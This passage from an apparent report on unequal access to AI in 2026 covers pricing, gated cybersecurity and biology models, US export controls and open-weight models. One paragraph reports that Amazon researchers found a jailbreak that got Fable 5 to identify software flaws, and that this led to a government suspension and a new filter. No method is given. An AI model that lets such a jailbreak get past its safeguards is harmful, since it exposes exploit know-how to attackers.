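A limit can also change how people behave before they reach it. In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, Donner draws on his earlier work on mobile internet, where people with prepaid data went online in short visits and watched their balance. He expects people to ration AI the same way. If he is right, unlimited chat on a small model may help poor users more than a few messages a day on a large one, because they can experiment and ask follow-up questions without worrying about running out. The argument still rests on an analogy with mobile data, because no published study appears to have tested it on chatbot users in poor countries.

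### How much does a delay of months matter?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone won't close an emerging gap in access to intelligence itself. The spending figures give this some support. When prices fall, everyone can buy more, but a company that already spends thousands of dollars per employee can add far more tokens than a person who spends $8 a month.

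The usual reply is that the best models soon become cheap or free, and 2026 offers good examples. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 came out weeks after Fable 5, cost less to run and was better at many tasks. Similarly, after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, $20 subscribers waited less than two months for Opus 5.5, which was out by late October and beat Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

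The release of Fable 5.2 in November reopened the gap, at least for some kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, it scored 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5. On one measure of office work, Opus 5.5 remained slightly ahead. Someone who can't afford the newest model may therefore lose a lot or nothing, depending on the job.

For a fixed task, such as translating a letter or explaining fractions, waiting a few months for a free model that can do it usually matters little. Once a free model does the job well, a better one adds almost nothing, so people who wait lose only the help they would have had in the meantime. That loss can still be serious for an urgent problem, such as a medical question that needs an answer this week.

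A delay matters much more when people compete for the same prize. Suppose a contract always goes to the best bid, and one bidder's model is always three months behind the others'. She can keep losing even as her model improves, because theirs improve too. The winners can also spend their earnings on better tools for the next round.

*The Subscription Gap*, by an academic who writes as baronca, describes a conference dinner at which all six guests paid for AI, five of them $200 a month. Baronca worries that better slides and more polished grant proposals will become the norm, which would hurt colleagues who can't afford the tools. The story doesn't show that a $200 plan won anyone a grant. Baronca also points out that AI helps researchers who work in a second language or without a large team, so a cheap plan could still leave them better placed than before.

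Many real cases mix both kinds of task. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* proposes publicly funded tokens for every American. It gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant owner in Texas with a free chatbot. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, and her largest competitor uses it to undercut her prices. A free model can probably explain the notice and help her write a reply, but it is less likely to help her match a competitor that runs better models on its whole supply chain all day.

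Judging by Ramp's figures, a lot of business work seems closer to the fixed kind. The companies in its data compete with one another, and many could afford to use frontier models more, yet they moved work to cheaper ones. The newest model is probably worth its price mainly where a lot depends on a small advantage, as in financial trading or a major lawsuit. In those fields, people who wait for a model's price to fall will often face opponents who already use the next one.

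## Who is shut out by rules rather than by price?

Until the spring of 2026, most people who could pay could use the best models on sale. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. By the end of June, the US government was helping to decide who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Choosing the customers

The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a general-purpose model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave eleven named partners access to search their own systems for flaws. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and all eleven were American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which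 the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Most customers couldn't apply. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which hosted the model, said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that its staff would contact the organisations on the list. Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

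OpenAI also restricted some of its models, but it vetted a wider group. In mid-April it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Users who prove more about themselves get a model that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's short list.

On April 16, OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). At first, only approved business customers in the United States could use it. They had to show that they did legitimate research with a public benefit, had safety oversight, and kept the model in a secure system. By September, OpenAI had opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

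The government's formal role began on June 2 with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

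The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Selective access can therefore favour institutions with little money, though in this case only American ones.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave its security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order relied on export controls, which restrict the technology foreigners may receive. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according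 to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Americans lost access as well because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality while they were using the service. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a German engineer in Chicago is also a foreign national. Many people also reach Claude through another company's software, in which case Anthropic may see only that company's account. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a business could break the rule if one of its tools passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

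The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government's side is harder to assess because its letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern.

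American institutions got access back first. On June 26, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. At that point, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign security partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

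Fable 5 was more restrictive when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Most subscribers could use the model within their plan for only one more week, and then had to pay extra.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before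 criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios reports in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government approved the companies, while OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad.

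OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. But in ChatGPT, the strongest version required at least a Plus plan, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). The rule no longer barred people on the free tier, but they had to pay to use that version.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

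Secrecy also affects competition between developers. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer can't easily prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen.

### Who can apply in December 2026?

By autumn, Anthropic had replaced its invitation list with an application process. The table shows the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

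| Tier | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team, for authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, now taking longer |
| Specialized, for tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

A volunteer who maintains free software can apply for the lowest tier with a $20 subscription, a passport or other government photo ID, and a phone with a camera. People on the free plan can't apply. The middle tier requires much more. For example, a small security firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

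An approved firm needs a separate approval to use the model in security work for clients, and it can't yet sell them a product that lets them query the model themselves. A small hospital could hire an approved firm, but that would probably cost more than using the model directly.

Life scientists can apply to a similar programme at Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is open only to organisations, although OpenAI now hosts the model for organisations without a business account (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*).

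According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, approved users pay the same token prices for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, and less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

Some people can't use even the ordinary services because of where they live. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba or North Korea, among other places. Anthropic also refused to serve companies based elsewhere if owners from such countries held a majority stake. These exclusions probably help explain why DeepSeek is so popular in China, Belarus and Cuba.

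### Why let defenders go first?

A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. If both get the model on the same day, attackers have an advantage because they need one flaw that still works, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and get them onto millions of machines. Giving defenders access first gives them time to do this.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear. So Anthropic's caution had some basis beyond marketing.

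People without access benefit too. When the makers of a phone's operating system fix a flaw, they protect a shopkeeper in Lagos as well as a bank in New York. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and later offered $35 million in credits to groups that help volunteers secure their software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

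This argument supports a short delay for a model with a new and dangerous ability, but it gives less support to the June order. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, attackers gained little from Fable 5 that they didn't already have. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. If the order had worked as written, it would have cut off foreign defenders while leaving American criminals with access. In the government's favour, foreign states do run serious hacking operations, and officials may have had to decide before they knew how much the jailbreak revealed.

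A head start also works less well in biology, because nobody can fix human bodies the way developers can correct software and send the correction everywhere within weeks. If a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, a two-month delay would achieve little, so the restriction would have to last much longer or the safeguards would have to be very good.

### Leicht's permanent periphery

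Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the events of 2026 were an early sign of a lasting division between countries. He counts 193 countries with no frontier developer to tax or regulate. He expects three pressures to push American companies and officials to serve trusted, mostly American customers first.

The first reason to restrict access is fear of misuse, which led to the Mythos restrictions. The second is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Leicht's earlier essay *Cut Off* cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier depend partly on distillation. A company that has to recover its costs before rivals copy its model has a reason to check its customers carefully.

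The third pressure is scarce compute. When chips are short, a company that serves a foreign buyer has to take capacity from someone else, so money gives that buyer less bargaining power than it would with ordinary software. The US government might insist that American firms be served first. Leicht also expects it to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

The excluded countries would still face the risks. Criminals can attack a hospital in any country, and a foreign competitor with better AI can undercut a local manufacturer. But without access, those countries couldn't defend themselves as well or use the same tools to compete. Leicht expects them to grow more slowly than countries with frontier AI and to lose influence, though not to become poorer in absolute terms. His advice is for "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but no frontier developer,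 which he thinks have enough to offer in return for guaranteed access. He says low- and middle-income countries usually lack strategically vital assets.

### How long did the delays last?

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, until the public could use Fable 5 | April 7 | June 9 | 63 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |
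| GPT-Rosalind, for eligible organisations outside the US | April 16 | By September 11 | Up to 148 |

Leicht wrote that future models could face delays at least as long as Mythos Preview's two months. So far, the delays for general-purpose models have shortened. By November, Anthropic was releasing the public and restricted versions of a new model on the same day. Better safeguards made that possible, and competition presumably helped, because a company earns little from a model it can't sell.

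The executive order could lengthen the wait again. Leicht describes its 30 days as the period before public release, but the order's text puts them before release to other trusted partners, so the public might wait for the government and then for the partners. The June order also showed that access can end within hours. A foreign company that depends on a model has to plan for that even if the average delay is short.

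The early restrictions divided a few large institutions from everyone else more clearly than they divided Americans from non-Americans. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, so nearly all American businesses waited until June 9, as Kenyan and Brazilian ones did.

### Does a head start grow?

Leicht's argument relies heavily on his claim that the effects of a two-month lag could "quickly compound". Whether they do depends on what the leader gains from being early.

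Suppose AI raises productivity by 20 percent a year, and a foreign firm gets every new model two months later than its American rival. The foreign firm will be about 3 percent less productive than the rival, and the gap will still be about 3 percent ten years later.

Leicht fears a second case, in which each two-month head start also wins the American firm customers or patents worth 1 percent of its size, which the foreign firm never recovers. With six such gains a year, the American firm would be 82 percent ahead after ten years.

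He gives plausible examples, such as early discoveries in research and advantages in financial trading, but no measurements. The 2026 head start is weak evidence that advantages compound. He writes that American firms and agencies had reportedly used that head start mainly to defend against attacks, although he also cites reports that the NSA may have used Mythos for offensive operations. Much of the defensive work ends up in software everyone uses.

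Compounding also requires that excluded countries have no good alternative. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although Leicht wrote that Chinese firms seemed to be giving up on open release. As long as such releases continue, a country that loses access to American models can use an open-weight model instead, which nobody can switch off.

### What do ordinary users miss?

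Most users of Fable 5.2 lose little by not having Mythos 5.2, because the differences that matter are in cybersecurity and parts of biology. Anthropic gives separate scores for Mythos only where Fable's safeguards affect the result. On a test of scientific research with computer tools, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent.

GPT-Rosalind's advantage was also modest on most of OpenAI's own tests. It scored 27.5 percent in medicinal chemistry, while the generally available GPT-5.5 scored 25.1 percent. In genomics, the scores were 21.6 and 20.4 percent. The gap was larger for help with laboratory procedures, where GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 percent. A university lab that failed OpenAI's review would have missed some useful help, but could have done most of the same work with GPT-5.5.

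In the spring, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its general programming ability, so for nine weeks even a software company with no interest in hacking had to use a weaker model. Safeguards that block only dangerous requests shut out far fewer people, provided they don't also block too much harmless work.

Defenders who can't get through the vetting still have the most to lose. A Linux fix protects everyone who installs it. But if a state government in Nigeria runs its payroll on software written for it alone, Glasswing partners are unlikely to check that software, so the government's own staff would need access to a capable model to do it. Since October, they have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, but only with a paid account and the required documents, neither of which an attacker needs to download an open-weight model.

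## What does an open-weight release give to people with little money or compute?

Downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't require a passport, a paid plan or a company's approval. Running it is much harder because it is far too big for a home computer, so most people who benefit from the release will use it on somebody else's machines.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, ten days after unveiling the model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more of the second, refining stage of training, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

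### What fits on which machine

To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory. The memory it needs depends on how many bits it uses to store each parameter:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The 8 is the number of bits in a byte. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantisation, shrinks the model to a quarter of the size, usually with a small loss of quality.

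K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A common kind of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit version would need 18 chips. The Chinese technology writer 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same two sizes and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running the model.

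The real requirement is higher. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts K3's download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, presumably because some parts of the model need more precision. The weights alone would then take 20 chips, and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The download would take about a week on a 20-megabit-per-second connection.

TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. This reduces the computation needed for each answer but not the memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

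The table applies the same rule to some smaller models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists two of them among the releases of early 2026: Nanbeige 4.1 3B and Sarvam 30B, which comes from an Indian company.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | A recent phone |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
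| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming computer |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | A laptop with 96 GB of memory or more |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A large data-centre server, or several smaller ones |

Laptops with that much memory cost thousands of dollars, and servers that can hold Kimi cost hundreds of thousands.

A model that runs on a phone works without a connection, costs nothing per question and keeps the conversation on the device. That could help a health worker in a village with no signal. But a 3-billion-parameter model stores far less knowledge than a frontier model and makes more mistakes, and the health worker may have nobody nearby to catch them.

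People with a good gaming computer can run open-weight models that trail the best models by a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* about models small enough for a consumer graphics card.

They also need to know how to set the model up. In Society and AI's *Beyond the Open-Weights*, Will Lee, a computer science graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes moving from paid services to open-weight models on local hardware for his research on schoolchildren's computational thinking. He needed professional graphics hardware, particular software, constant maintenance and knowledge that education departments don't usually teach. Most schools would find this harder than he did.

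### Letting someone else run it

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for all of K3's users and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a model's developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Those companies host the model and sell access to it by the token.

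On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven hosts for the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to a company running the chosen model. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so competition between hosts hadn't yet lowered the price.

K3's licence may be one reason. A company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can ask for a fee in those agreements, which would make it harder for large hosts to undercut Moonshot's prices. A school or clinic that runs K3 for its own use doesn't need an agreement.

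Even without a price war, hosting saves small users a great deal of money. Suppose a school sends K3.1 Pro 1,000 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Moonshot's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, the school would pay 1.4 cents per question, or about $5,100 a year. If it bought its own server, it would pay many times that and leave the machine idle most of the day. A host spreads the cost of its servers over thousands of customers.

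The school can also move to another host if its current one raises prices or closes. It has no such option with a closed model that only the developer and its partners may run.

But hosts need chips, and the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So a business in Kenya that uses a hosted open-weight model may well depend on an American data centre and American rules.

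Those rules could change. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts that less than a week after Moonshot unveiled K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. A ban might have forced American hosts to drop K3, though hosts elsewhere could have kept running it. K3.1 Pro runs on Huawei's systems, which gives countries that can't get American chips another way to host it.

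### Are open-weight models cheaper?

The next table prices the five-million-token agent task from earlier, again without discounts for repeated text. Kimi K3's prices are those at its release.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 | $56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $28 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $21 |
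| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 | $14 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | $14 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much as the best closed models and the same as OpenAI's mid-sized one. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi cost less than Kimi. But the cheapest closed models also cost little. The same task costs 70 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so someone who only needs a small model may save nothing by choosing an open-weight one.

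Open-weight models may still be part of the reason small closed models are so cheap. Martin Alderson makes this argument in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, comparing open-weight models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut the price of an old drug and earn their profits from new ones. He argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices fivefold, a huge number of customers would switch to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work. This threat can hold prices down even if few customers switch.

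The price changes of 2026 fit this account. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that the model now cost less than some Chinese open-weight models, as Roytburg reported. Customers had good open-weight substitutes for Luna but not for OpenAI's flagship, whose price rose over the same year.

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at Ramp, attributes the falling prices to competition between OpenAI and Anthropic and to customers choosing simpler models. Small models also get cheaper to run as chips and software improve. Open weights probably helped lower prices too, but nobody has measured by how much.

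If Alderson is right that open-weight models make closed ones cheaper, even people who have never heard of open-weight models benefit from them. Counting only the users of open-weight models would then understate how much these models help people with little money.

### Three months behind, or six?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier.

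By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Between releases, the lag grows by one day each day. K3 was 95 days behind at its release, so someone who kept using it until the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out was 194 days behind by then.

Other researchers have found longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index of many tests, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 (June 2026) about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

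In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
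|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Barry's estimate also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

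How far open-weight models appear to lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which means it matched GPT-4o, released that May. But SemiAnalysis, which averaged four tests, found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

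An overall score also hides large differences between tasks. In independent tests of work with business software, K3.1 Pro scored 73 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70 percent. On a test of scientific computing, Moonshot's own figures give Kimi 38.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 68.1 percent. Kimi came fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index but 13th in Agent Arena, where its rank was based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. It was still first among open-weight models in that ranking.

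All these lags describe the best open-weight models, which people with little money can use only through a host. Someone with a gaming computer may be up to a year behind, and someone relying on a model on their phone is probably further behind. None of the measures includes the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

### Who uses open-weight models?

People around the world have downloaded Chinese open-weight models more than 10 billion times, according to China's industry ministry. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reported the figure in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a single copy can serve millions of people. The total also doesn't show how many downloads came from poor countries.

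Usage figures seem to conflict. One report cited by RedMonk found that the share of business tokens on OpenRouter going to Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent by the summer of 2026. But only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg.

Both figures can be right. OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare models and look for low prices, while many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The first figure counts tokens, so a few heavy users can dominate it, while the second counts companies. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and they may use an open-weight model inside another company's product without knowing it.

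For poor countries, the best evidence is still Microsoft's estimate of DeepSeek's popularity in Africa. Most users there probably rely on DeepSeek's own free chatbot rather than a copy of its weights, so part of their gain comes from the company offering a free service, which it could also do with a closed model.

### What researchers can run

Research papers give a more detailed picture, because authors usually name the models they used. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract this information from 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the papers published since 2023, 54 percent used an open-weight model and 48 percent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many using both.

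Most researchers used small open-weight models. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44 percent of the mentions where model size was known. At 16 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can provide.

Use of the largest open-weight models was more concentrated. Dong and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for use across research institutions, where a higher number means more uneven use. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open-weight models with over 70 billion parameters, compared with about 0.82 for both closed models and small open-weight ones. Part of the difference may be because fewer papers use large models, and a few papers can't be spread over many institutions.

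Open-weight models were also more common in the research of richer countries. GDP per person was 20 to 33 percent higher, depending on the year, in countries where the share of papers using these models was 10 percentage points higher. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth. In 2025, countries that relied more on older, much smaller language models tended to have lower incomes.

These correlations may arise, as the study also suggests, because a researcher can use a closed model with a credit card and an ordinary laptop, while running an open-weight model locally takes more powerful hardware. A poor university may therefore find the closed model easier to get. Hosted open-weight models also remove the need for that hardware, but the study measured which models researchers used, not where they ran them. The correlations don't show that open weights favour rich countries, since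 richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

Researchers who do run open-weight models can keep repeating their experiments, which closed services don't guarantee. By June 2026, a third of the papers that used closed models had used at least one that its developer had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from the three big companies had been shut down. A poorly funded laboratory can't check or extend those results with the same models, because access to them is no longer sold.

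### Adapting a model to local needs

Developers of commercial chatbots have little reason to make them work very well in a language whose speakers can't pay much. With open weights, a government or charity can do that work itself, starting from a model that someone else paid to train.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, in late 2025. It built the model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which already supported 119 languages. People's Daily reports that local users have received it well, but gives no figures. Singapore is rich, but the model also covers languages spoken in much poorer countries nearby.

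In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health adapted one of Meta's Llama models to Swahili for a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. The women need only a basic phone to use it, because Jacaranda Health runs the model.

The Indian company Sarvam published two of its own models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the larger one needs about 53 gigabytes of memory, so an Indian university could run it on one data-centre chip.

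Baxter and Germani (2026) make a similar case for medical imaging in *Foundational values for foundation models*. Researchers in poorer countries can take a large published model and train only a small addition to it, which needs less data and computing power. But they warn that these researchers may come to depend on whichever rich country hosts the models. Their article is a philosophical argument and does not measure how much such researchers have gained.

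In all these cases, a few skilled people do work that could benefit many others. So the number of poor people who could download a model themselves matters less than whether a nearby organisation has the money and skilled staff to adapt one and keep it running.

### Will developers keep giving models away?

Nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American one, on December 1. By Raschka's measure, it was 175 days behind the best closed models. Without the Chinese releases, users of open-weight models would be about three months further behind.

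China's government presents open models as a public good for developing countries. In July, it launched an international AI organisation in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping warned there of "new historical injustices" from unequal access. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, point out that the country whose technology the world runs on gains leverage over other countries. Open weights limit that leverage because China can't take back a model that others have already downloaded, though it could still withhold the next one.

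James Landay of Stanford warns that organisations can't fully examine where an open-weight model came from and so "might not know what's in there". An organisation that runs the model on its own machines can at least block it from sending data elsewhere.

Several developers have become more restrictive. Meta, which popularised open-weight language models with Llama, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Alibaba restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max, though it released a 27-billion-parameter version under a standard open source licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, but its terms for K3 are stricter. These restrictions mostly affect big companies, but they can raise the prices that hosts charge small users.

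Some developers also make users wait for the weights. According to RedMonk, Chinese companies typically publish them 10 to 14 days after a model's release, while American companies have often taken 100 days or more, if they publish them at all.

Open-weight releases are hard to fund because training a leading model is expensive and anyone can host the result. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in late 2025 that there is often no obvious way to fund the development of open-weight models. Companies that publish them usually have another reason. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Alibaba wants cloud customers, and Moonshot needs other companies' computing power. The Chinese state also subsidises some developers, but any of these incentives could disappear.

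In June 2026, Alderson imagined that within a year developers might stop releasing most or all of the best open-weight models. Halfway through that year, that hasn't happened. Moonshot has published two leading models since June, and Amazon released Ergo about a year after Garman's remarks. If the releases did stop, people could keep using K3.1 Pro for as long as someone was willing to host it, but it would fall further and further behind the most capable models.

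## If everyone had the same access, would everyone gain equally?

If every adult had a good connection and a free account with the same frontier model, people would still differ in schooling, spare time, money and the help they can get from others. Several older technologies that were free or cheap to use helped better-off people most, and the same might happen with generative AI.

### Free news, free courses and home computers

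Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) argued in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* that when the media report more on a subject, people of higher social status learn about it faster than others, so the difference in knowledge grows even if everyone learns something. This became known as the knowledge-gap hypothesis. It mainly concerns science and public affairs, and the researchers didn't expect it to hold for subjects like sport or gardening.

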